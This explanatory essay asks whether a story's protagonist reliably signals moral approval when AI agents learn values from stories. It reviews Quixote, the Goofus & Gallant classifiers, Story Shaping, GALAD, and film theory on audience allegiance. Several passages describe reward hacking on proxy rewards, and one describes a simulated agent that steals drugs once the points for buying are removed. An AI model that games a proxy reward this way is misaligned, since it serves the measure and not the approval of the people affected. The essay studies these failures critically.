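# Whether narrative role tracks moral approval when machines learn values from stories

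## The argument for having machines copy the protagonist

In February 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that machines could learn human values by reading stories. The university's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), gives the example of a robot that has to pick up someone's prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line and pay. Robbery is the fastest and cheapest option, so a robot that has learned only to save time and money will choose it. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, rewards the robot whenever it "acts like the protagonist in a story", and not when it acts at random or like the antagonist. Protagonists in stories about pharmacies wait in line, so the robot learns to do the same.

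A protagonist is the character whose aims and actions organise the plot, whether or not that character is good. The proposal therefore assumes that a character's leading role is sound evidence that people approve of what the character does, and this assumption could be false. It matters beyond one system from 2016 because researchers now study the effects of adding synthetic stories to language models' training data, as *Story Imprinting* (2026) notes.

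### Values, rewards and proxies

The pharmacy errand is a small example of a general problem. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a larger one, a very capable system whose only goal is to cure cancer. Such a system could steal resources and kidnap people for experiments to reach that goal. Forbidding each harmful method as someone thinks of it does not help much, because the system keeps searching and uses the closest method that nobody forbade. General prohibitions work little better. According to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), Riedl told a 2017 workshop that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics fail because they never define "harm", which might be physical or psychological.

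Value learning is the idea that a machine could perhaps learn values that programmers cannot write down. In the usual picture, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) sets out, a person's values assign a worth to each possible outcome, the person's behaviour reveals some of those values, and the machine estimates them from what it observes. Writing values down has remained difficult since 2016. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) still calls computational representations of values "notoriously difficult to engineer".

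In Riedl and Harrison's proposal, what the machine learns affects what it does through a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Riedl's group, describes reinforcement learning as learning by repeated trial to collect as much future reward as possible. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the medicine and loses 1 point for every minute it takes. Robbery takes two minutes and scores 8, while queueing and paying takes nine minutes and scores 1, so the robot robs the pharmacy. If the reward function also gives 5 points for standing in line and 5 for paying, because the protagonists of pharmacy stories do both, the honest trip scores 11 and the robot queues.

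Those extra points are a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. A program can check whether an action matches one in a story. It has no comparable way to check whether people would approve. Proxies go wrong in a characteristic manner, and Soares illustrates it with an old suggestion by the researcher Hibbard, who proposed training a system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures and then letting it act so as to produce many of them. The cheapest way to do that is to manufacture vast numbers of small animatronic figures that imitate happiness. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

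Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a definition of reward hacking from Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts with a "reference policy", which is some existing way of behaving. A proxy is correlated with the true reward if the two scores tend to rise and fall together across the situations and actions that policy produces, with a correlation coefficient r greater than zero. The definition doesn't limit how far the scores may diverge in situations the reference policy never reaches, and a machine that maximises the proxy may well go to those situations. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the machine with less true reward than the reference policy earned. For a robot that copies protagonists, the proxy is resemblance to the protagonist and the true reward is approval, and the two could agree in every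 pharmacy story ever written but diverge in other situations.

Harrison argued in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that showing a robot how to behave would take a great many demonstrations to convey values, whereas stories are plentiful. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), including Riedl and Harrison, add in *Learning Norms from Stories* that people find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. Riedl (2016) points out in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that a story can also make a character's thoughts explicit, which no recording of behaviour does.

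### Five premises

The case for rewarding a machine when it acts like the protagonist comes apart into five premises:

1. Stories carry the values of the people who tell them.
2. A reader, or a program, can pick out the protagonist.
3. What protagonists do is what tellers and audiences approve of.
4. Across many stories, the cases that fit outweigh the exceptions.
5. A machine rewarded for acting like protagonists will act in approved ways outside stories.

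Riedl himself supplied much of the support for this argument in a radio interview two weeks after the announcement, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016). He told the host, Ira Flatow, that storytellers cannot help putting their values into their stories, which is premise 1. He also said that they give their protagonists "the values we wish to see in good upstanding citizens". Protagonists "exemplify the things that we see as the best parts of our society", he said, while antagonists are the opposite and "get their just desserts". This is one of the strongest statements of premise 3. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* makes the same claim, that protagonists enact the values of their culture in everything from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. Frazier and colleagues write more cautiously that protagonists *often* exemplify the virtues a culture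 idealises.

The remark about just deserts introduces a second kind of evidence, which is what happens to a character, whatever their role. Riedl thought a machine could use this to learn which behaviours lead to bad outcomes. But it can conflict with the evidence from narrative role. If the protagonist of a novel is a murderer who is hanged at the end, a machine that goes by role would copy him, while one that goes by outcome would learn to avoid what he did.

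Premise 2 is mostly easy to satisfy if "protagonist" has its ordinary meaning. Science Friday's teaching guide to the interview defines a protagonist as the main character, who must overcome obstacles and barriers, a definition that doesn't require the character to be good. On that definition, a program could look for the character with the most scenes, or the one whose goal drives the plot, and premise 3 would be a substantive claim that might be false. But Riedl's description can also be read as defining a protagonist as a character who shows a society at its best. Premise 3 is then true by definition, but premise 2 becomes very hard to satisfy, because a program would need to know which characters behave well before it could identify the protagonists, and the stories were supposed to teach it that. The argument works only if "protagonist" means the same thing in both premises, and the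 structural meaning is the useful one.

Premise 3 also has to hold for individual acts, because a reward function scores what the machine does at each step. Even if audiences like the hero and the hero is decent overall, the machine is rewarded for lying to guards if the hero lies to one.

The argument includes premise 4 because nobody thinks premise 3 always holds. Flatow objected that a machine watching television would conclude that everything is about shooting. Riedl replied that learning systems pick up the most common patterns, and that antiheroes are rare among them. In *Designing a Moral Machine*, a magazine report on the work, Keats similarly suggests that the sheer volume of literature should filter out individual writers' biases.

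The last of the five premises, that what a machine learns from stories will carry over to situations outside them, is the least supported. Riedl wrote that agents acting in accordance with social values "will naturally avoid" situations that harm or inconvenience people. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* reported in 2016 that Quixote worked best on jobs very similar to the stories. There is reason to expect this, because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note. A character may wait in line out of respect for the others, from fear of the security guard, or because the line leads to the counter, and these motives could lead to different behaviour once the guard leaves. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls the wider difficulty the value generalisation problem. Human values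 depend heavily on context and do not seem to reduce to simple principles, so knowing how someone judges familiar outcomes is not enough to predict how they would judge new ones. The problem gets worse as the machine becomes more capable.

### Whose approval?

Whether an act counts as "approved" depends on whose approval is meant. The author or the audience may approve of it, or it may meet the standards of a culture, and these can differ over a single scene. For example, a novelist who despises duelling can write a duellist whom readers adore, in a country where duelling is a crime.

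Riedl switches among these without saying so. He told WABE that stories encode "the values of the writers", then said that reverse-engineering those values would let researchers build in the morals of a society. In Riedl and Harrison's *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), the research paper behind the announcement, the machine learns values "tacitly held by the culture" that produced the stories. A story's lessons can also depend on its audience. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that people and language models draw from stories, describes an old view in narrative theory that stories invite readers to infer lessons rather than giving them explicit rules. Readers who infer lessons can reach different ones, including some the author never intended.

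The argument needs the approval of a culture, or at least of the people among whom the machine will work. The other customers in the pharmacy have to find the robot's conduct acceptable, though they did not write the stories and may never have read them. An author's approval is useful only as evidence of this wider approval, and the argument relies on premise 4 to connect the two, by having whatever is peculiar to each writer cancel out. What people approve of also varies by place and time. Riedl told the 2017 workshop that different cultures would need different agents, which raises the question of who decides what each agent reads. Frazier and colleagues worked with an American children's comic that has run since 1940, but used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because the social conventions in it had changed so much.

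None of this makes an act right, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* against methods that imitate human behaviour or opinion. They cite Riedl and Harrison among the researchers who take this approach. That few people tell the truth does not imply that lying is ethical. Adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" makes the inference valid, but then the machine also copies the small, steady amount of cheating that studies find in most people. Approval is no safer a guide than conduct. They give the example of a Pennsylvania constitutional convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

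A defender of stories can fairly reply to half of this that stories don't record how people actually behave. If storytellers give protagonists the conduct they wish to see, then a machine that learns from protagonists learns people's ideals and not their everyday cheating. This reply is exactly as strong as premise 3. One could also select only stories whose heroes behave well, but then the machine's norms would come from the principles of whoever selected the stories. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this argument about training examples in general.

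The other half of the objection stands, since ideals can be wrong too. It does not defeat the argument as stated, because premise 5 claims only that the machine's conduct will be approved, and a pharmacy robot that behaves as its neighbours think proper would be worth having. Frazier and colleagues have the same aim. They define "normative" behaviour as behaviour that conforms to expected social norms, and remark that morals are harder to define. Georgia Tech's announcement reports a larger hope, that the method is a "primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning, and approval would not be enough for that.

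### A strong claim and a modest one

The claim that machines can learn from protagonists has a strong and a modest version. The strong version covers any protagonist in any story. Riedl described it to Flatow as the long-term vision, in which a computer would be fed the stories of an entire culture, including its television, films and popular fiction, and would work out the values itself. The modest version covers simple stories told to show how a task should be done. Quixote used stories of this kind. Riedl called them "very childlike" and really a kind of procedure, and gave the example of John, who walks to the bank and stands in line waiting for the teller.

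The premises are easy to grant in John's story, which has only one character, so nobody can mistake the protagonist. Riedl said that people asked for stories this plain tend to describe what *should* happen. But then the approval comes from the request, because the teller has in effect answered the question "how does one behave at a bank?" and John is a name attached to the answer. Peng and colleagues made this almost explicit in 2023 with a method in which a designer supplies one example story, such as a few lines about eating a Pop-Tart and showering before work, and the agent earns reward for making its own world resemble the world of the story. The designer has endorsed the story by choosing it, and the main character's status adds no further approval.

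The comic that Frazier and colleagues used, *Goofus & Gallant*, is close to the modest end. Its makers designed the two main characters so that Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Frazier and colleagues call Gallant the protagonist and Goofus the antagonist. Because these labels follow the characters' conduct, the match between role and approval is guaranteed and is not evidence that protagonists in other stories behave well.

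So success with commissioned stories is very weak evidence for the strong claim, which is the one that would preserve the original appeal of using stories. Harrison favored stories over demonstrations because stories are plentiful. That is true of novels and films but not of stories that researchers pay people to write for a robot, and Frazier and colleagues list the expense of these stories as a drawback of the 2016 method. Riedl still had a practical reason to start with them. He told WABE that AI could not yet truly understand novels and films, so his group asked people for stories that were "more like explanations".

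## How stories have been turned into rewards and labels

Quixote, the system that Riedl and Harrison announced in 2016, takes a set of short stories about one task and produces a reward function that gives an agent reward for doing what the stories describe. No step in the system identifies a protagonist. *Learning from Stories* (Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl) applied it to a trip to the pharmacy, and a separate paper with the same title (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) applied it to a bank robbery. The two studies use almost the same method on stories that most people would judge in opposite ways, so comparing them is a good way to find out what the reward measures.

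### From stories to a reward

The people who write the stories know nothing about the agent's world. They skip steps that seem obvious and word the same step differently, and some make mistakes. So a program first clusters sentences with similar meanings, such as "John entered the bank" and "John walked into the bank", and counts each cluster as one event. It discards any sentence that fits no cluster and works out which events can come before which.

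Riedl's group had built this stage earlier, as a system called Scheherazade. In Georgia Tech's description, it learns "a normal or 'correct' plot graph", a map of the events and their possible orders. But clustering can detect only what is normal, not what is correct, because the program keeps a sentence when other people wrote something similar. If one writer in sixty has the customer hand back surplus change, the program discards that sentence as it would a typing error.

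Quixote then arranges the cleaned stories in a trajectory tree. Stories that open with the same events share a branch until they differ, so every path from the root to a leaf is one whole story. The tree also records how far the agent has got. Without that record, an agent that earned points for entering a building could collect them forever by walking in and out.

The next step is to match each event to one of the agent's actions. For example, "Go to the bank" might match an action called "go inside bank". A researcher can do the matching by hand or use software that compares the wording. Events without a match are removed from the tree.

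Then come the rewards. The agent earns points for any action that moves it on to a next event in the tree. In the pharmacy version the number of points is

reward = 10 × (share of the original stories that contain the event)

and everything else costs 1 point. An event in 90% of the stories earns 9, and one in 20% earns 2. Suppose that 90% of the stories have the customer walk into the pharmacy and 20% have the customer thank the pharmacist. Walking in is then worth four and a half times as much as saying thank you, though nobody admires it more. Suppose also that 5% of the writers, in a playful mood, have the customer pocket a chocolate bar. If that event survives the cleaning, it earns half a point, while helping a stranger pick up dropped coins costs a point because no story mentions it. Harrison and colleagues call the share an event's "importance", and they acknowledge that they know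 of no definitive way to set such values.

Finally the agent learns by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and it corrects the estimate after each step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, α scales each correction, and γ scales the weight given to later rewards. The pharmacy study used α = 0.5 and γ = 1, so later rewards counted in full. Suppose the agent's estimate for paying is 4. It pays and receives a reward of 9, and its best next action has an estimate of 3. The bracket comes to 9 + 3 − 4 = 8, so the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. After enough repetitions, the agent has found the sequence with the highest total reward, including steps that no writer mentioned, such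 as the walk from the bank to the pharmacy.

This procedure takes no account of why a character acted. Inverse reinforcement learning methods come closer, because they work backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Harrison and colleagues distinguish their own problem from inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that the stories mark out a space of "believable behaviors", and they try to keep the agent inside it. Riedl had talked to WABE about reverse-engineering the values in stories, but the 2016 system did not attempt this.

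### Pharmacy World

The pharmacy study uses a small simulated grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring medicine home. Strong drugs are better than weak ones, but they require a prescription as well as money, and a medical examination fails to produce a prescription a quarter of the time. The agent can generally get what it needs either by dealing with the person in charge or by taking it. Taking it is quicker because the agent doesn't have to ask first.

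Harrison and colleagues wrote the 213 stories themselves and matched events to actions by hand. The stories produced a tree of 827 nodes. They skipped the story-cleaning step, saying that earlier work had tested it thoroughly. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent had learned a policy with three branches. If the examination at the clinic succeeds, the agent goes to the bank for money, buys the strong drugs and goes home. If the examination fails, the agent gets the money and then tries the doctor's office. If that fails too, which should happen about one time in sixteen, it settles for the weak drugs. All three routes match stories in the collection, and none involves theft.

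In a user study, 83 people then watched pairs of replays and made 199 comparisons. Viewers picked Quixote over an agent rewarded only for getting home with drugs by 74 votes to 20, with 14 ties. Quixote did worse against an agent that the researchers had modelled on three human players, with 14 votes to 42 and 35 ties. Some of that is noise, because the two agents behaved identically when the first examination succeeded, and 12 of the 33 viewers still picked a winner. The rest seems to come from a difference in efficiency, as the human players kept trying for a prescription before doing anything else, whereas Quixote went to get money between the two examinations.

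All these comparisons measured which agent seemed more *humanlike*. That is a sensible measure for a virtual character, but it doesn't capture approval, since a person who robs a pharmacy is also humanlike.

Harrison and colleagues then removed one event at a time from the tree and retrained the agent. Most removals did no harm, but when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs, the agent stole instead. Buying takes at least one more step than stealing, and the agent loses a point for every unrewarded step, so without the points for the purchase, stealing scored higher. Something similar happened when software matched events to actions. It matched "buy strong drugs" with both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, but picking them up without asking is theft. Unless the reward for purchasing was large enough to make up for the extra step, the agent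 stole the drugs and still received points for buying them.

Riedl described this limitation accurately at the time, in a comment quoted in the LessWrong post *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. He said that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. A rule against stealing would still have applied when buying earned no points, but this preference came from those points and disappeared without them. The agent behaved honestly because the researchers had written 213 stories in which the customer pays.

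### Robbery World

For their bank robbery scenario, Harrison and Riedl used 60 stories that an earlier project had collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers had to describe how they thought a bank robbery would take place, using simple sentences with one verb and no pronouns, and two characters named John the bank robber and Sally the teller. In the sample story that Harrison and Riedl print, John shows Sally his gun, demands the money and leaves with it. Sally calls the police, who catch him, and he is convicted. John is plainly the protagonist in the structural sense, since the plot consists of his plan and its consequences.

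The simulated bank has 97 actions, divided among John, Sally and the police. A run ends when John gets away with the money, the police arrest him, or he dies. Cleaning the 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differ only in the order of events.

This time software did much of the matching, by turning words into lists of numbers (vectors) in such a way that related words get similar lists. Adding up the vectors in a sentence gives a vector for the sentence, and the same goes for an action's label. The similarity of an event E to an action A is then an average over the event's sentences:

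sim(E, A) = (1/n) × [cos(e₁, A) + cos(e₂, A) + … + cos(eₙ, A)]

where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. A pair counts as a match if its similarity clears a threshold. An action that advances the plot earns 2 points multiplied by the similarity, so a match of 0.8 earns 1.6 and a match of 0.6 earns 1.2. Any other action costs 1 point. Unlike in the pharmacy, the share of stories that contain an event has no effect on its points.

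Harrison and Riedl first ran two baselines without any stories. When they rewarded the agent for reaching any ending, it had the police arrive immediately and arrest John before he got the money. When they rewarded it only if John left with the money, he walked in, took the cash from the register and walked out without dealing with anybody. Harrison and Riedl classed both results as inconsistent because neither matches a plot in the collection. That classification is odd if the standard is moral approval, since a theft that frightens nobody is surely better than one in which a man points a gun at a teller. A robbery that the police prevent is surely better too, although arresting a man who hasn't yet done anything is also objectionable.

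With stories and hand-made matches, the agent learned a sequence that does correspond to a plot in the collection. The automatic matches were less reliable:

- At a threshold of 0.8, only 3 plots survived, with a tree of 11 nodes. The robbery went ahead without the police, because the software had found no match for the events that involved them.
- At 0.7 there were 52 plots and 117 nodes, and the result was close to the one from hand-made matches.
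- At 0.6 there were 2,936 plots and 6,047 nodes, and the agent started collecting points for many different events by having John show Sally the gun. The software was matching events that had no real counterpart. "John sees Sally" was one of these, since no available action amounts to seeing her.

The sequence at 0.6 still counted as consistent with the stories, though Harrison and Riedl concede that most people would find it unnatural. Riedl had suggested that a machine could learn from villains being punished, but the result at 0.8 shows that the police could drop out of the story because of a weakness in vocabulary. Even when the police do arrive, the arrest doesn't act as a punishment, because it earns points for advancing the plot, just as demanding the money does.

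In Robbery World, Harrison and Riedl were trying to make believable characters for video games. A game designer wants a bank robber who robs the bank in a recognisable way, so it would be unfair to treat the work as a failed attempt at moral instruction. A single policy chose every character's actions, not just John's, so Sally earned points for calling the police just as John did for demanding money. Georgia Tech's announcement describes a reward for acting like the protagonist, which doesn't fit Robbery World. It fits the pharmacy well enough, but only because the agent could control only the customer there.

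In both studies, the agent earned points for typicality, meaning how often an act occurs in the stories, not whether anyone approves of it. In the pharmacy study, the share of stories that contained an event set its points. In the bank study, the cleaning step removed unusual sentences before the agent could earn points for them. Both papers describe the stories as defining "a space of acceptable behavior", and the same way of turning stories into points produced an honest customer in one and a robbery in the other. Approval entered through the choice of stories. Typical conduct is often also approved, as when a customer pays, but where the two differ, this kind of reward follows typicality.

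### Labels from Goofus and Gallant

The American children's comic *Goofus & Gallant* offered a way round this problem, because the moral label can be read from which character is acting. Frazier and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from the strip and labelled those describing Gallant's behaviour normative and those describing Goofus's non-normative. They then trained several programs to predict the label from the sentence. The best result, 90.8%, came from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. People who attempted the same task got 81.8%.

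Those figures measure agreement with the comic, so they don't show that BERT judges behaviour better than people do. A person guessing the label for "He finished his chores before playing" draws on their own sense of how children should behave, whereas BERT had seen hundreds of labelled examples of what this strip approves of, and perhaps also of how its writers tend to phrase things. Agreement with the comic is still useful, because its makers intended the labels as moral instruction. The labels therefore record the makers' approval, unlike Quixote's counts of events.

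Frazier and colleagues also tested the trained models on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plot situations for writers, and on a collection of science fiction plot summaries. Accuracy fell on both. Neither collection has characters like Goofus to supply the labels, so Frazier and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the behaviour was surprising. This fits their definition of normative behaviour, which refers to *expected* norms, since a breach of expectations is surprising. But people would also be surprised to see someone run into a burning house to save a stranger, and they wouldn't be surprised by a bribe in a corrupt town. Even a perfect score on these collections would therefore have shown only that the model could detect unusual behaviour, so typicality is a problem here too.

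### The normative prior

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) connected the comic-trained classifier to an agent. They call the classifier a normative prior because it gives the agent expectations about proper behaviour before the agent starts a task. The agent receives a reward from the task and a separate judgement of each action from the classifier, based on a sentence describing the action.

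They tried several ways of combining the task reward with the classifier's scores. One is to multiply them. If the task gives a reward of r for an action, and the classifier scores the action N for normative and M for non-normative, the agent receives r × (N − M). With r = 2, N = 1.5 and M = 0.5, the agent receives 2, and with the two scores swapped it receives −2. A drawback is that when the task reward is zero, the agent receives nothing, however kind the action is. Another method, policy shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies the agent's own score for each available action by N − M just before the agent chooses.

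The tests used three small text games. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the shortest route involves beating an informant and shooting the robber. An agent with only the task reward learned this violent route. Agents that used multiplication almost always took a longer route, in which the hero questions the informant politely and persuades the robber to surrender. In Clerk World, the agent stamps forms in a post office, and each time it helps somebody it loses the chance to earn points for a form. The agents that used multiplication learned to help almost nobody. The policy-shaping agent helped much more but earned only about 40% of the highest task score.

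In the third game, Playground World, two of the agents took normative actions about 40% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret. Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if it was neither necessary for the task nor a cause of failure, a definition that, taken literally, includes interrupting a teammate.

How good were the classifier's own judgements outside the comic? Al Nahian and colleagues publish its average confidence for each action, and some of the scores are strange:

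| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier labels making fun of people as normative, but not walking south. This is partly because it rates sentences written by 50 crowd workers, whom the researchers asked to describe each action in a phrase. The sample answer for eating a carrot is "He ate the carrot but it was gross." A description of walking south can take on an unpleasant tone in the same way. Each action had three such descriptions, and in Superhero World the choice among them changed what the agent learned. It strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third.

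So the gains in Superhero World are real but fragile. The comic contains information about approval, and some of it carried over to a bank robbery that no strip had depicted. But rewording an act's description could reverse the classifier's judgment of it, and an agent rewarded according to those judgments could increase its reward by exploiting such errors.

### Asking which principle applies

In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) tried to record what makes an act right or wrong, which a simple label of right or wrong leaves out. Crowd workers looked at images from the comic with the characters' names removed, judged whether the behaviour was socially acceptable, and named the social principle that the child was upholding or violating. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 principles, such as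 politeness, caution and cleanliness.

The paper started with 900 annotations and dropped those where workers could not agree on the comic's own label, which left 772 comics. This is a reasonable way to clean data, but the disagreements show that some readers who didn't know which boy they were looking at didn't see his conduct as the strip intended. This presumably happens more often in stories whose characters are less clearly good or bad than in a comic this clear-cut. The paper doesn't report how many of the dropped cases came from moral disagreement and how many from unclear pictures.

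Predicting the principle was hard. The better of two models, which used text alone, ranked the correct principle first 32.3% of the time, where guessing among 13 would give about 8%. People scored 13.9%, but the gap means little because the model was tested on 155 comics and people saw only one for each principle. Still, readers shown a scene of good behaviour couldn't reliably tell which of the 13 principles earlier readers had seen in it. When the researchers merged the list down to eight, the human score rose to 23.5%, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from overlapping categories, such as being cooperative and being helpful. Any method that infers a general value from an example faces the same ambiguity.

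### Story Shaping

Riedl's group returned to turning stories into rewards in 2023, with the method called Story Shaping, in which a designer supplies a single example story. Peng and colleagues convert the story into a knowledge graph, a set of three-part facts such as (you, drink, coffee). As the agent plays a text game it builds a second graph of its own world, and it earns a bonus whenever a new fact in that graph also appears in the story's. The full reward at each step is

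r′ = r + α × (n × ρ) + β × e

where r is the game's own score, n is the number of newly matching facts, ρ is the bonus for each match, e is a bonus for exploring, and α and β set the weight of the two bonuses. The story's graph doesn't record the order of events, so the agent has to discover by trial that clothes go on after the shower.

The method worked well for everyday routines. In a game about getting ready for work, agents trained with and without a story both won every time. The story-trained agent stopped for breakfast and a shower, so it took 16 steps on average instead of 7. Peng and colleagues' automatic measure of common sense isn't independent evidence, because it adds up the same bonus the agent was trained to collect. But they also asked people, and 64% thought the story-trained agent showed more common sense and awareness of social norms in that game, against 9% for the other.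 Stories written by ChatGPT gave similar results, so the method didn't require a human storyteller.

The same paper shows most clearly how little a leading role implies about approval in these systems. Peng and colleagues wrote quests for four characters in a fantasy game, an adventurer, a thief, a thug and a bum, and trained an agent on each. Viewers then saw two agents and had to say which was, for example, the thief. Between 58% and 73% chose correctly, depending on the character, and most of the rest were split about evenly between choosing wrongly and being unable to tell. Every agent also won its game every time. Each agent was rewarded for resembling whichever character its story depicted, so the thief agent played a thief about as readily as the adventurer agent played an adventurer. This was intentional, because the researchers wanted game characters with distinct personalities.

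### What replaced these systems

By 2022, some researchers were taking their moral signal directly from people's judgements rather than from fictional characters. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an agent called GALAD to play 25 text adventure games. Its moral signal came from Delphi, a language model that some of the same researchers had helped to train on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, such as that killing a bear is wrong. GALAD chooses among moves suggested by a smaller model, which was trained on transcripts of earlier play. Each training example was weighted in proportion to 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is Delphi's estimate of the probability that the move is bad. A move with a P(bad) of 90% therefore had a tenth of the influence of a move with a P(bad) of zero.

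GALAD did 25% less harm than the next best agent, relative to how much of the games each completed. It also got slightly further, though no agent averaged even 4% of the available score. The player of an adventure game controls its hero, and the games often reward the hero for bad behaviour. *Zork I*, for example, gives points for breaking into a house and stealing things. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues added transcripts of perfect play to an older agent's training data, the agent learned more about what successful heroes do in these games, including burglary, and its average harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16.

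Asking people directly also has problems. Crowd workers who looked at scenes from the games agreed with the benchmark's existing labels for whether an action was good or bad only 67% of the time. But even a wrong answer is a judgement about whether the action is acceptable, whereas an action's frequency in a set of stories, or the fact that a particular character did it, is a substitute for a judgement that nobody was asked to make.

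All of these systems are now historical. Developers today generally start from a large language model, which can read a novel and discuss whether its hero behaved well. They shape the model's conduct with people's ratings of its answers and written descriptions of how it should behave. Its training text still includes many stories, but usually without event trees or Goofus and Gallant labels for what the characters do.

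## Being central, being followed, being favoured and being approved

People use the word "hero" for the character a story is about, for the one they root for and for the one who behaves well. They rarely notice the difference, because one character often fits all three descriptions. The argument for copying protagonists has a similar weakness. Premise 2 says that a program can pick out the protagonist, premise 3 says that people approve of what protagonists do, and together they treat four properties as one:

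- A *central* character is a protagonist in the purely structural sense, whether good or bad.
- A *followed* character is one whose actions, knowledge and feelings the story lets its audience see.
- A *favoured* character has the audience on their side, so people hope that things turn out well for them.
- An *approved* character is one whom somebody, whether author, audience or culture, judges to act well.

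Being central and being followed regularly go together. Ohio State University's *Narrative 2*, a textbook chapter, describes a kind of narrator with access to the thoughts of one character, "almost always the protagonist". If all four properties went together as reliably, a program that found one of them would also find the others.

### Smith's three levels

Viewers often say they "identify with" a character, usually meaning that they share the protagonist's thoughts and feelings. The film scholar Murray Smith thought this expression mixed up several responses, and in *Altered States* (1994) he replaced it with recognition, alignment and allegiance.

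Recognition means assembling a character from the details in a story. Film viewers mostly do it without noticing, because the details are attached to one actor's body, but Luis Buñuel made it difficult in *That Obscure Object of Desire* by having two actresses play the same woman. A program reading a novel has to do something similar when it works out that "Rick", "Mr Blaine" and "he" are one man, and Premise 2 depends on this step.

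Alignment is the access a story gives to what a character does, knows and feels. AI researchers use the same word for making a system's goals fit human values, so "story alignment" is a safer name for Smith's concept. Its two components are spatial attachment, the extent to which the story follows one character's path through space and time instead of moving among several, and subjective access, how much the audience learns about a character's mind. These can vary separately, since a film can stay beside a man for two hours without revealing what he thinks. Seeing through a character's eyes doesn't guarantee access to their mind either, and horror films often use a point-of-view shot to hide who is looking.

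Allegiance means siding with a character because of how we evaluate them. According to Smith, a viewer must have what seems like reliable access to the character's state of mind, understand the context of the character's actions, and judge the character morally on that basis. Viewers then rank the characters in order of preference. Smith (2026) still holds this view in *Walk the Line*, describing allegiance as sorting characters into "an evolving moral hierarchy" that determines where our sympathies lie.

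Story alignment doesn't entail allegiance, because it gives viewers information about a character that can turn them against him or her. Smith's example is the horror film *Maniac*, which follows a murderer closely and reveals what he thinks and feels. Most viewers are repelled by what they learn. Even viewers who side with a character need not share the character's feelings. Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Noël Carroll, in which a character faces a monster called the Green Slime. The character fears the Slime, while the viewer is anxious for the character.

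Access to a character can still change whom we side with. In Alfred Hitchcock's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1956), a couple called the Draytons kidnap the son of Ben and Jo McKenna, American tourists in Morocco. The first part of the film stays almost entirely with the McKennas, so Mrs Drayton looks like a plain villain. Later the film spends time among the kidnappers and shows that she feels guilty and wants to protect the boy. Story alignment gives the audience evidence about a character, which can make the character more sympathetic, as it does here, or give more reasons for disgust, as in *Maniac*.

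### Three places where the properties separate

The Sherlock Holmes stories separate the central character from the followed one. Holmes's investigation organises the plot, but Dr Watson narrates most of the stories, so readers go where Watson goes and know what Watson thinks. Holmes generally keeps his reasoning to himself until the end.

A program could plausibly measure attachment by counting the scenes in which each character appears, and access by counting the sentences that report each character's thoughts. Finding the central character is harder, because the program has to work out whose goal explains the events. If it counted thoughts instead, it would choose Watson over Holmes, and a machine that then copied Watson would learn to accompany Holmes and record his cases.

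*A Clockwork Orange*, in which the violent young Alex tells his own story, is a better-known example than *Maniac* of a film that follows a character audiences don't favour. Grčki argues in *From Bad to Worse* that we don't sympathise with Alex, or with the murderer Patrick Bateman in *American Psycho*, and that we watch such films for the questions they raise, such as how a society should respond to people who enjoy violence. This is a philosopher's judgement, not a survey result, and some viewers surely find Alex charming. But it is at least clear that viewers can hear his thoughts for a whole film without taking his side.

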